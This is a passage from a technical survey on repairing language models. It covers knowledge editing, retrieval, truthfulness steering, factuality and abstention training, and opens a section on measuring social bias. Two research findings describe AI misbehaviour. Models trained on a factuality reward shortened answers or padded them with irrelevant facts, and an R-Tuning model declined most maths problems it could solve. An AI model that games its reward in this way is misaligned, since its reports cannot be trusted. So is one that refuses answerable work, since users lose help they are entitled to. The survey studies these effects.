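MEMIT, which Meng and others published in 2023, stores a whole batch of facts and spreads the change over several layers. For one layer, let $K_1$ and $V_1$ hold the new keys and values, let $R = V_1 - WK_1$ be the corrections they need, and let $K_0$ hold a sample of keys to preserve. In practice $K_0$ comes from about 100,000 facts in Wikipedia. The change $\Delta$ minimises

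$$\|\Delta K_1 - R\|^2 + \|\Delta K_0\|^2$$

The first term is the error on the new facts and the second is the disturbance to the old ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\Delta = R K_1^\top \left(K_0K_0^\top + K_1K_1^\top\right)^{-1}$$

$K_0K_0^\top$ plays the same role as $C$ in ROME, but the new facts no longer have to be fitted exactly. A large batch can therefore result in imperfect edits and some damage to old facts.

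Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, remove this compromise by allowing only changes that have no effect on the preserved keys. They compute the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$, keep those with an eigenvalue of zero as the columns of a matrix $\hat U$, and form the projection

$$P = \hat U \hat U^\top$$

The columns of $\hat U$ are at right angles to every preserved key, so $PK_0 = 0$. For any change $\Delta$, it follows that

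$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

and the block returns the same values for the preserved keys as before. This is null-space projection, which researchers have also used against social bias. Because the projection already takes care of $K_0$, its term can go. AlphaEdit instead minimises

$$\|\Delta P K_1 - R\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2$$

where $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits and the last term discourages large changes. The solution is

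$$\Delta P = R K_1^\top P \left(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I\right)^{-1}$$

The two-dimensional case shows what this costs. If $k' = (0.6, 0.8)$ is the only preserved key, then $P = I - k'k'^\top$. Leaving out the penalty on large changes, the smallest allowed edit that fully corrects $k_* = (1, 0)$ is

$$\Delta W = r\,(1, -0.75)$$

This edit moves $k'$ by $0.6r - 0.6r = 0$, as intended. But it moves a third key, $(0.6, -0.8)$, which isn't in the preserved sample, by $1.2\,r$, whereas ROME with $C = I$ would have moved it by $0.6\,r$. The projection moves the disturbance from the protected directions to the others.

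The guarantee covers the sampled keys and combinations of them, in the edited blocks. It doesn't cover other facts, and only a penalty term protects earlier edits. The guarantee is also approximate, because eigenvalues are almost never exactly zero in practice and Fang and colleagues treat anything up to 0.01 as zero. If the key of the fact to be corrected lies entirely within the protected directions, $Pk_*$ is zero and no edit is possible.

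Even so, AlphaEdit did much better than MEMIT on Llama 3 8B after 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. Its efficacy was 98.9%, against 65.7% for MEMIT, and its success on paraphrases was 94.2% against 64.7%. Its specificity was 67.9% against 51.6%, but the unedited model had scored 89.5%, so the edits still damaged many neighbouring facts. On GPT-J the gap in efficacy was about one point, because MEMIT already scored 98.6%.

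### What happens after thousands of edits

Every edit slightly affects some keys it shouldn't, and these errors add up. Later edits are also applied to a model that earlier ones have damaged. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used MEMIT to write 100 facts into Llama 3 8B in five batches of 20. Success on the first batch fell sharply as later batches were added, and the later batches were themselves less and less successful.

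AlphaEdit delays the collapse. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, ran the published code and confirmed AlphaEdit's efficacy, generalisation and specificity at 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. The table shows efficacy on CounterFact, in percent.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
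| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

Efficacy here is measured as a choice between two answers, so a score near 50% is no better than chance. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J's strange recovery is real or a fault in the evaluation, which is a reason not to treat 5,000 edits as an exact limit. The side effects in Llama 3 8B are clearer. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 over the 10,000 edits. Its score on XSTest, which checks that a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that sound similar, dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits, even though none of the edits were related to safety.

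After 2,000 edits, the edited models also often wrote incoherent text, a problem the standard scores don't detect. Fang and colleagues had reported that text from the edited Llama 3 8B matched reference texts about the new fact with a score of 32.4, but Suresh and Hariharan's replication got 3.4. A bug in the text-generation code was part of the cause, but fixing it helped only the unedited models. Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether another bug or the editing itself caused the rest of the problem.

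The results also depended on the model's design. AlphaEdit reached 99.8% efficacy on Qwen2.5 3B, while specificity fell only from 84.0% to 80.0%. This is among the strongest editing results of 2026 on the standard measures. On Gemma 2 2B, its efficacy was 45.3%. Gemma 2 rescales each MLP block's output before adding it to the residual stream, which probably breaks the assumption that the effect of a change in $W$ reaches the residual stream unchanged.

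### Storing edits beside the weights

Other methods leave the original weights unchanged and store the edits separately. SERAC (2022) keeps them in a memory. A classifier predicts whether a new question concerns a stored edit, and if so, a small second model answers it. GRACE (2023) stores the activations that edited prompts produce at one layer, each with a replacement value, and substitutes that value when a new input's activation is close enough to a stored one. WISE (2024) copies the second matrix of an MLP block, writes the edits into the copy, and sends each input through either the copy or the original. In all three methods, preserving the model's other behaviour depends on recognising which inputs an edit should affect.

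Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *REPAIR*, extend the design of WISE. If $W'$ is the edited copy, they measure how much it would change the output for the current key,

$$\|(W' - W)k\|$$

and use the copy only when this exceeds a threshold. Training pushes the number up for edited questions and down for unrelated ones. REPAIR also trains similar edits together, so that they interfere less with one another. After each round it checks which edits have failed, deletes the copy with the highest failure rate and trains a new one on the failures. When it merges several copies, it gives more weight to those that fit their edits well.

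On Llama 3 8B, after 1,000 edits from the question-answering dataset ZsRE, the shares of correct edits, correct paraphrases and unchanged unrelated answers were:

| Method | Edits | Paraphrases | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| MEMIT | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| GRACE | 0.93 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| REPAIR | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.89 |

GRACE kept nearly all its edits and left everything else unchanged, but it had done little more than memorise the prompts. REPAIR had the best balance, but it answered only about two-thirds of the edited questions correctly, down from 94% with a single edit. It also lowered the model's MMLU accuracy from 65.9% to 63.3% after only 100 edits, which Wang and colleagues call a slight change. A developer who allows at most a 1% or 2% loss of capability would have to reject it.

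### Tests on questions the model gets wrong

The success rates so far come mostly from tests that editing researchers designed for their own methods. Yang and colleagues instead tested whether editing could fix a model's wrong answers. They collected 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets, including SimpleQA, and kept those that a model answered wrongly, 12,715 of them for Llama 2 7B Chat. They then edited in the correct answer to one question at a time, starting each time from the original model, and asked the question again. Earlier papers had led them to expect about 96% success, but the average over six methods was 38.5%. A form of fine-tuning called FT-M was best, at 61.1%, followed by ROME at 58.5%, MEMIT at 55.2%, WISE at 21.6% and GRACE at 1.2%.

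This drop comes mainly from the new way of testing rather than the questions, since the same methods also did much worse on the older datasets under the new test. Editing papers often use teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token of the answer after being shown the correct tokens before it. If the model gets a token wrong, the tester replaces it with the right one before going on. The test also ends where the correct answer ends, so nothing the model would have written afterwards counts. Yang and colleagues instead gave the model a task instruction, let it write its own answer and stop by itself, and had GPT-4o mini judge the result.

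They then changed these conditions separately, using 3,000 questions and Llama 3 8B. The stopping point had the largest effect for several methods. With ROME, 78.3% of answers were right when they cut them at the length of the correct answer, but only 55.6% were right when they let the model continue until it stopped. For WISE, the figures were 48.2% and 10.8%. In one case, the edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first Nobel laureate in physics, then kept repeating the name. In another, it wrote that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

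How much that matters depends on the use. A program that needs only a name could cut off the rest, and a repeated right answer at least means that the edit has added the fact to the model. But a chatbot's user reads the complete reply, so the stricter test is the relevant one there. Teacher forcing is harder to defend for any use, since a deployed model never receives the correct answer as input.

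When Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 edits one after another, success fell to about 10% on average. ROME and MEMIT succeeded at most 0.2% of the time on all three models tested. FT-M still answered 40.5% of the edited questions correctly, but it preserved at most about a fifth of unrelated answers, and almost none on Llama 3 8B.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, point to a different flaw in the older tests. Before editing, Llama 2 7B already answered between 37% and 61% of the questions in three common editing datasets correctly. They therefore built a benchmark from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and kept only verified errors, about 2,000 for each of three models. FT-M, which had scored close to 100% on the older datasets, corrected only around 60% of the errors in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B.

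GRACE was generally the best of seven methods at correcting answers to the original question in this benchmark, despite the 1.2% above. The results probably differ because Huang and colleagues asked the edited question in the same form, while Yang and colleagues put an instruction in front of it. Even with teacher forcing, that instruction lowered GRACE's score on Llama 3 8B from 99.8% to 41.2%, because the input no longer came close enough to the stored activation to trigger the edit. On rephrased questions in the Wikidata benchmark, GRACE did worse than the unedited model.

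A true correction also changes related facts, which researchers call ripple effects. When Jakub Pachocki replaced Ilya Sutskever as chief scientist of OpenAI, the birthplace of OpenAI's chief scientist changed from Russia to Poland. Huang and colleagues tested models on questions about such changes, with up to six steps of reasoning. The edited models mostly did worse than the unedited ones, except when the researchers put the new fact in the prompt. The unedited models had got some of these questions right despite being wrong about the underlying fact, perhaps because they had memorised the answers separately. If so, correcting one stored fact won't correct the others, but the edit can still damage them.

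### How editing researchers have responded

Several papers from 2026 propose new methods to address these problems. In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, Jung, Son and Lim (2026) write that existing editors often overfit to the editing prompts and harm general abilities as edits accumulate. Their method, GLIME, also trains the model's preferences between generated answers and rehearses earlier edits while adding new ones. They report that edits generalise better and general capabilities remain intact.

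On a harder test, editing can be reliable for only a small number of edits. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) measured how well models followed instructions after several edits in a row. With Qwen2.5 7B, a method called RoSE beat AlphaEdit, WISE and GRACE at up to 40 edits, with an overall score of 64.9%. With Llama 3.1 8B, it led at up to 20 edits, with a score of 67.3%, but fell to 59.2% at 40. These tests used far fewer edits than the thousands in the AlphaEdit experiments, and RoSE's scores were below the high success rates on the older tests.

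A better defence of editing weights may come from outside the standard benchmarks. Gu and colleagues' patches for outdated code, which also change columns of $W$, more than tripled the share of coding tasks solved. Solving these tasks requires working code, so raising the probability of one token isn't enough. The result is evidence that a narrow change to an MLP block can repair what a model writes, though it doesn't settle whether thousands of factual edits can coexist.

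AlphaEdit is still a common point of comparison. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026), which investigates whether edited models have adopted their new facts only superficially, uses AlphaEdit and two newer editors, RLEdit and UltraEdit, to represent current practice.

### Editing or retrieval

An alternative to changing the weights is retrieval, which means finding a document with the right answer and adding it to the prompt. Huang and colleagues tested a simple version, in-context editing, which puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. It corrected more errors than any of the methods that change weights, and it was the only method that clearly improved answers to rephrased questions. It improved answers to questions with several steps of reasoning at most marginally. In Llama 3 8B, it left about 60% of unrelated answers unchanged, while every weight-changing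 method except FT-M left fewer than 40% unchanged.

A developer who controls the prompt and can reliably find the right document therefore usually does not need to edit the model, especially for facts that change often. Replacing a document is quick and leaves the model unchanged, whereas each new chief scientist would require another change to the same weights. The user can also check the document, which is impossible with an edited weight.

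However, in-context editing had an advantage over a real retrieval system, because the right fact was always in the prompt. A search may miss it, particularly when the question mentions the subject only indirectly. The model may also fail to use what the search finds, like the model that still gave 1998 as the year of Google's founding when the document gave 2001. In-context corrections are also vulnerable to user pressure. They were easily overturned when Huang and colleagues challenged each corrected answer for up to ten rounds. ROME and MEMIT edits persisted well in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, though not in Llama 2 7B.

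Editing is also more practical when a developer releases weights for others to download, because the developer can't make every user run a search system. It is also more practical for a model that runs offline, or one for which extra text in every prompt would cost too much. Editing a few stable facts can be worthwhile, provided the developer tests the edited model on freely written answers and on unrelated questions.

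Retrieval methods can also use ideas from editing. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) describes LightEdit, which selects the relevant facts from a search and adds them to the question. While the model writes its answer, LightEdit lowers the probabilities of what the model would have said from memory, so the old answer is less likely to override the new one. The paper reports that LightEdit outperforms existing methods for long sequences of edits on the ZsRE, CounterFact and RIPE benchmarks. LightEdit addresses the problem of models ignoring the retrieved facts, but the search can still fail to find the right one.

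## Making a model more truthful in general

To edit a model, a developer has to supply both a question and its right answer. This is feasible for a single fact, such as the host of the latest Olympics, but not for a general tendency to assert falsehoods, because no finite list covers every question on which the tendency can appear. A developer could write the answers to all 817 TruthfulQA questions into a model's weights, and the model might still repeat a superstition that isn't among them. Sometimes the right reply is "I don't know", and a list of facts can't determine when, because that depends on what the model has learned.

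General repairs therefore try to change how the model chooses an answer. Most assume that the model already contains some signal of what is true, or of how reliable its memory is, and make its output depend more on that signal. The main objection is that they may teach the model only caution, or the style that a benchmark rewards, without increasing the number of answers it gets right. To test this, researchers have to count right answers, errors and abstentions separately.

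### Steering towards truthful answers

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tested whether the attention heads of LLaMA-7B encode whether an answer is true. They paired each TruthfulQA question with its true and false reference answers, which gave 5,918 pairs, and recorded every head's output at the last token. For each head they trained a probe, a linear classifier that predicts from this output whether the answer is true. Many heads did no better than chance, but the best probe was right 83.3% of the time, about 40 percentage points more often than the model's own answers. They took this gap as a sign that the model encodes more about what is true than its answers show. The comparison favors the probe, because random guessing would get half of its true-or-false cases right.

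Their method, ITI, selects the 48 heads with the best probes. For head $h$ in layer $l$, let $a_l^h$ be its output, $\theta_l^h$ the direction from the average output on false answers to the average on true ones, and $\sigma_l^h$ the standard deviation along that direction. At every token, ITI shifts the selected heads:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_h Q_l^h\left(a_l^h + \alpha\,\sigma_l^h\,\theta_l^h\right)$$

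Here $x_l$ is the residual stream and $Q_l^h$ maps the head's output back into it. The strength $\alpha$ was 15. Because the added vector is constant, a developer can also build it into the model's bias terms, which makes the steering a permanent part of the weights.

ITI raised the share of truthful answers from 31.6% to 49.1%. Li and colleagues' main score is this share multiplied by the share of informative answers, and dividing the score by the truthful share shows that informativeness fell from about 97% to 89%. The model also replied "I have no comment" more often when they increased $\alpha$. Even if every uninformative reply counted as truthful, 37.7% of the steered answers would still be both truthful and informative, compared with at most 31.6% before, so caution explains only some of the gain.

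However, ITI barely changed accuracy on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, from 25.7% to 25.9%. Putting a few TruthfulQA questions with true answers in the prompt worked as well as ITI on free answers (49.5% truthful, with no loss of informativeness) and raised multiple-choice accuracy to 32.5%. ITI also increased the model's loss on ordinary web text from 2.16 to 2.48, a 38% rise in perplexity.

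The best evidence that ITI does more than fit TruthfulQA comes from three other tests, on which Li and colleagues used the same directions unchanged. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (real Google queries), from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. All three were multiple-choice, so the model couldn't gain by declining to answer.

More recent steering methods avoid some of these costs. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) points out that ITI applies the same strength to every answer and can turn right answers into wrong ones, and gets better results by adjusting the strength to what the model is writing. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) uses control theory to compute the steering. It raised Llama 3 8B's combined truthfulness and informativeness score by about 17% while keeping more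 than 96% of answers informative. On the multiple-choice versions, *LinEAS* (2025) had smaller gains, at most about 5% on MC1 and 7% on MC2. The directions seem fairly stable. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), a direction found in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B also worked in the version trained to follow instructions.

The side effects researchers find depend on what they test. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) steered models to rely more on documents in the prompt. The models made better use of documents with updated facts, and their scores on general benchmarks mostly held up. But when a document was a distractor, every steering method significantly reduced accuracy.

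### Contrasting layers

Contrastive decoding needs a second, weaker model. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses an early layer of the same model instead. Applying the output matrix to the residual stream after an early layer shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. Let $q_N$ be the final layer's probabilities and $q_M$ those of the early layer. As in contrastive decoding, the score of a token $t$ is $\log q_N(t) - \log q_M(t)$, and DoLa considers only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the most likely one. At each step, DoLa sets $M$ to the candidate layer whose predictions differ most from the final layer's.

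DoLa relies on the idea that factual knowledge enters in a model's later layers, so it scores each word by the log of the ratio between its probability in the final layer and in an earlier one. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Washington State, and "Seattle" has a probability of 0.4 in both layers while "Olympia" rises from 0.05 to 0.3. Ordinary decoding would pick Seattle. DoLa gives Seattle a score of 0 and Olympia a score of 1.79, so it correctly picks Olympia.

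Chuang and colleagues tested four sizes of LLaMA on TruthfulQA. The 33-billion-parameter model shows why a single truthfulness score can mislead (all figures in percent):

| Decoding | Truthful | Informative | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.5 | 69.0 | 38.1 |
| Contrastive | 81.5 | 45.0 | 62.7 |
| DoLa | 56.4 | 92.4 | 8.2 |

Contrastive decoding scores highest on truthfulness, but the model declined to answer most of the questions. DoLa made the model answer far more often, so the share of answers both truthful and informative rose from 31.7% to 49.1%, but the share of false answers also rose, from 37.5% to 43.6%. Accuracy among informative answers improved from 46% to 53%. A user who minds wrong answers more than unanswered questions might still prefer the unrepaired model.

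The improvement has not carried over well to other models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested DoLa on ten models, again with TruthfulQA. They first found that the original multiple-choice scores were too high because Chuang and colleagues had added up DoLa's raw scores as if they were log-probabilities, which can favour or penalise an answer for its length. After correction, the MC2 score for LLaMA-7B with DoLa fell from 0.64 to 0.52, still well above the 0.41 of ordinary decoding. Pythia 6.9B also improved on TruthfulQA, but did slightly worse on a second factuality test. Llama 3 8B stayed at 0.49 and Llama 3 70B at 0.56, while Qwen 2 72B fell from 0.63 to 0.46.

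Da Silva and colleagues then found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers were both low in the early layers and rose sharply at the same layer, so an early layer contained little information about which answer to discount. *PruneCD* (2025) found a related problem in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where DoLa often chose the earliest layer available. The early predictions had an average entropy of 11.75, and the maximum for this model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens is 11.76, so nearly all tokens had about the same probability. Subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change their order, so DoLa becomes ordinary decoding. *PruneCD* instead builds the weaker model by removing selected layers, which makes it worse at facts but still able to make informative predictions.

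### Training on factuality scores

If the right signal is hard to find inside a model, training can supply it from outside. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) had Llama 2 write several answers to a question and ranked them automatically, either by checking their claims against retrieved text or by using a model's confidence. It then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO). Let $\pi$ be the probability that the model in training gives an answer, $\pi_0$ the probability under the original model, $y_c$ the preferred answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. DPO minimises

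$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_0(y_c)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_0(y_r)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the original. On topics outside the training data, a larger share of the model's claims was correct than with RLHF or with decoding methods designed for factuality.

A preferred answer can still contain false sentences, and DPO makes the model more likely to produce them too. *Mask-DPO* (2025) trains only on the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one.

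Length is a harder problem because, as with FActScore, a model can raise its score by giving shorter answers. In the Meta report *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used a factuality score as the reward in reinforcement learning, and the model's answers became much shorter. When they also rewarded detail, the model could add correct but irrelevant facts. Asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

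Their final reward has three parts. If an answer contains $T$ claims, of which $F$ are correct, it earns

$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{better than the original model's answer}]$$

A single correct fact scores 0.50 on the first part and $0.69\lambda$ on the second, while fifty correct facts score 0.98 and $3.93\lambda$. A language model judges the third part, which penalises digressions. On six long-answer benchmarks, the share of false or unsupported claims fell by 23.1 percentage points on average, and the number of correct facts per answer rose by 23%.

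Because both measures improved together, the model can't have gained only by saying less. Chen and colleagues trained the model with a faster version of VeriScore, an automatic fact-checker, and tested it with the original, so the two versions may share blind spots. Testing with an independent fact-checker would make the evidence stronger.

### Repairing distilled models

Preference training can also damage abilities that nobody meant to change. Shubham and colleagues try to prevent this in distilled models whose original training text is unavailable. They start from triples of a prompt $m$, a desired completion $p$ and an undesired one $o$, such as a question about fortune cookies with "San Francisco" and "China" as the answers. With $P(y \mid m)$ for a completion's probability, averaged over its tokens on a log scale, they define

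$$\text{odds}(y \mid m) = \frac{P(y \mid m)}{1 - P(y \mid m)}$$

and minimise the average of

$$L = -\log P(p \mid m) - \alpha \log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(p \mid m)}{\text{odds}(o \mid m)}\right)$$

with $\alpha = 0.1$. The first term makes the true answer more likely. On its own it might make a similar false answer more likely as well, so the other term widens the true answer's lead.

To protect the model's other abilities, Shubham and colleagues use a proxy dataset, 10,000 samples of public text or instructions that stand in for the missing data. They look for a weight change $\delta$ that reduces $L$ while altering the predictions on the proxy data and the weights themselves as little as possible. For small changes, this means minimising

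$$\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top G\delta + \beta\,\nabla L^\top\delta + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\delta\|^2$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the repair and $\lambda$ penalises large weight changes. The curvature matrix $G = \mathbb{E}[J^\top H J]$ combines $J$, the rate at which the outputs change with the weights, with $H$, the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. Setting the derivative to zero gives the repaired weights:

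$$\theta = \theta_0 - \beta\,(G + \lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(\theta_0)$$

$G$ is large in directions where a small weight change has a big effect on predictions for the proxy data, and the inverse shortens the step in those directions. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and the gradient is 1 in two directions, one with a curvature of 99 and one with a curvature of 0. The weights move by $0.01\beta$ in the sensitive direction and by $\beta$ in the other. ROME uses its matrix $C$ in a similar way to protect the keys of one layer, whereas $G$ protects the predictions of the whole model, though only for abilities that the proxy data exercise. For a model with 1.2 billion weights, $G$ would have more than $10^{18}$ entries, so Shubham and colleagues approximate it with EK-FAC.

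They tested a single step of this kind on versions of GPT-2 and Qwen with 120 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Truthfulness log-odds on held-out TruthfulQA questions improved by 1.58% to 6.10%. On machine ethics, which tests whether a model prefers statements about decent behaviour, such as repaying a loan, the improvement was 5.26% to 8.55%. Perplexity rose by at most 1.56%, after an ethics repair. The truthfulness repairs raised it by at most 0.57%, and eight of the twelve lowered it slightly. The tables compare the repaired models only with the unrepaired ones, so they don't show how much $G$, rather than the small size of the step, limited the change in perplexity.

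The reported measure is the log-odds of the false answer against the true one, so lower is better and a positive number means that the model still prefers the false answer. In the most improved model, Qwen 1.2B, it fell from 5.25 to 4.93, which means that the false answer went from about 190 times as probable as the true one to about 140 times. (Some of that gap may reflect the length of the answers, since longer ones tend to have lower probabilities.) A drop in log-odds doesn't by itself make a model more accurate, because the preferred answer to a question changes only when its log-odds cross zero, and Shubham and colleagues don't report how often that happened. Percentage changes in log-odds are also hard to interpret, because the same drop of 0.32 from a starting value of 0.64 would count as a 50% improvement.

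*Enhancing Trustworthiness of Fine-Tuned LLMs via Regularized Subset Selection* (Shubham, Sharma and colleagues, ICLR 2026) presents an earlier version for developers who still have their fine-tuning data. This version identifies the training examples responsible for failures and reverses their influence with a similar curvature-based step. Near-duplicates would push the weights repeatedly in almost the same direction, so the method selects a small, varied set with a determinantal point process, which favours sets whose similarity matrix has a large determinant. For two examples with similarity $s$, the determinant is $1 - s^2$, which is zero for exact duplicates. The method improved measures of truthfulness, stereotyping and machine ethics by up to 21%, while reportedly worsening perplexity by at most 1%.

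### Training a model to say "I don't know"

None of these methods gives a model facts it never learned. On questions about such facts, a general repair can at best get the model to decline to answer, and asking for this in the prompt often isn't enough. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested leading models with prompts that set the penalty for a wrong answer at up to 100 times the reward for a right one. The models typically still declined less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong.

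*R-Tuning* (2023) sorts training questions by whether the model can answer them and fine-tunes it to decline the ones it can't. Models trained this way often decline questions they could have answered. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) traces part of the problem to conflicting labels. If two questions have nearly the same internal representation but the model answered only one of them correctly, it is trained to answer that one and decline the other, and it may then decline both.

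Reinforcement learning can reduce or worsen the problem, depending on the reward. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) reports that standard training, which doesn't reward abstention, cut Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's refusal rate on unanswerable mathematics problems from 30% to 8%. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for an error, which is Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule with a threshold of 0.5. Its training algorithm, GRPO, compares each reply's score with the average for replies to the same question. Training therefore encourages abstaining when the model's other replies are all wrong and discourages it when they are all right.

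With a reward of $r$ for declining, an answer with probability $q$ of being right is worth giving when

$$q - (1-q) > r, \quad\text{that is,}\quad q > \frac{1+r}{2}$$

Raising $r$ from 0 to 0.5 therefore moves the threshold from 50% to 75%. When Wei and colleagues did this, the share of errors on CRAG, the benchmark they trained on, fell from 19.4% to 15.8%, but the share of correct answers fell from 56.6% to 50.5%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that this reward directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination.

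Training with a fixed reward can fail completely. If a model gets most questions wrong at first, abstaining nearly always earns a higher reward than answering. Once the model abstains in all its replies to a question, they earn the same reward and GRPO has nothing to learn from. *KARL* (2026) calls this an "abstention trap" and reports it for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct trained on Natural Questions. Wei and colleagues avoided the trap with the same model but different training questions, so the choice of questions may matter. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the abstention reward during training. This had a modest advantage over the fixed reward, beating it on 17 of 31 datasets without lowering accuracy.

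### Caution or accuracy?

The TruthRL results show the difference between blanket caution and selective caution. The table gives average percentages over four question-answering benchmarks for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The last column is the share of attempted answers that were correct.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 38 |
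| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 37 |
| Reward for right answers only | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 | 37 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 60 |

R-Tuning and TruthRL made the model decline about equally often. After R-Tuning, its answers were no more reliable than before, so it did no better than if it had declined questions at random, and the objection is right for this method and model. TruthRL removed most of the errors, while the share of right answers fell by only about a percentage point. The model had therefore learned to recognise many of the questions it would get wrong, but had not learned new facts.

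On Qwen2.5 7B, R-Tuning raised reliability from 27% to 46%, but the model answered only about a fifth of the questions. TruthRL reached 59% reliability but lowered accuracy by about four points.

When the researchers gave Llama relevant documents, TruthRL raised the share of right answers from 37.7% to 44.4% and cut errors from 54.1% to 18.8%. Rewarding only right answers raised accuracy further, to 52.2%, but left 47.7% of answers wrong. Training for abstention is therefore the wrong choice for a developer who cares only about the number of right answers.

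Wei and colleagues also tested whether the models had just learned the style of the training benchmark. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, prompting alone gave 83.0% accuracy. The R-Tuning model declined 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%, while the TruthRL model solved 84.6%.

Caution alone is easy to induce. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) found a steering direction for abstention, and adding it made four models abstain on 94% to 99% of answerable questions. A truthfulness vector that overlapped with this direction would raise a model's truthfulness score without making any answer more accurate. Prompt wording also has a strong effect, as in Moon's tests. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), removing cautionary language from the prompt cut GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA from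 72% to 35%. With either prompt, the models tested were more likely to abstain on questions they would have got wrong, and a repair should improve their ability to distinguish those questions from the ones they would get right.

Even selective caution may miss the falsehoods that TruthfulQA was built to find. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether the result is true. The researchers trained models to refuse, using 1,000 hallucinations that had little connection to what the models had learned about the subject. The models learned to refuse similar questions, but refused only 28% of the time when the false answer came from a strong learned association. Popular misconceptions probably come from such associations, since claims like a broken mirror bringing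 seven years of bad luck appear many times in training data.

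## Social bias: what counts as a fault and how it is measured

Social bias usually isn't visible in a single output, whereas a single false answer can be checked against a good source. If a model advises an employer to reject a 60-year-old applicant, the advice may be sound. Any fault is in the difference between that advice and what the model would have said about a 30-year-old with the same CV. A few outputs, such as slurs, are faulty by themselves, but for most bias the measure $R$ has to compare outputs across groups.

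### Four kinds of bias

A stereotyped association links a group to a trait, as when a model is asked whether a girl or a boy is bad at maths and picks the girl without evidence. Unequal treatment in decisions means recommending different outcomes for people who differ only in a characteristic such as race or age. Unequal toxicity means a model's text about one group is on average more insulting or hostile than its text about another. Political slant is a systematic preference for one side's views. It concerns opinions more than social groups, so it needs separate tests.

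A model can have one of these faults without the others. It has to know the stereotype about girls and maths to recognise it in a text, but that knowledge need not affect whom it would admit to a maths degree. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya et al., 2026) tested whether models separate knowledge from decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated 697 scenarios, each with two equally qualified candidates from different social groups, and six other models answered two questions about them: who was likely to be selected, and who should be. In one scenario, two people compete for an interview for a job as a field service technician. Claude Opus 4.6 predicted that the White candidate would get it, citing documented discrimination, but chose the other candidate when asked who should. GPT-5.5 treated the two as equal on both questions.

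The order in which candidates are listed can also make comparisons misleading. The main runs always listed the candidate from the privileged group first. When Bhargava and colleagues reversed the order, they found that all six models, if forced to choose between identical candidates, favoured whichever came first. After averaging over both orders, the remaining preference was for the marginalised candidate. A fixed order could therefore make a model with that preference appear to have the opposite one.

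### Early tests with sentence pairs

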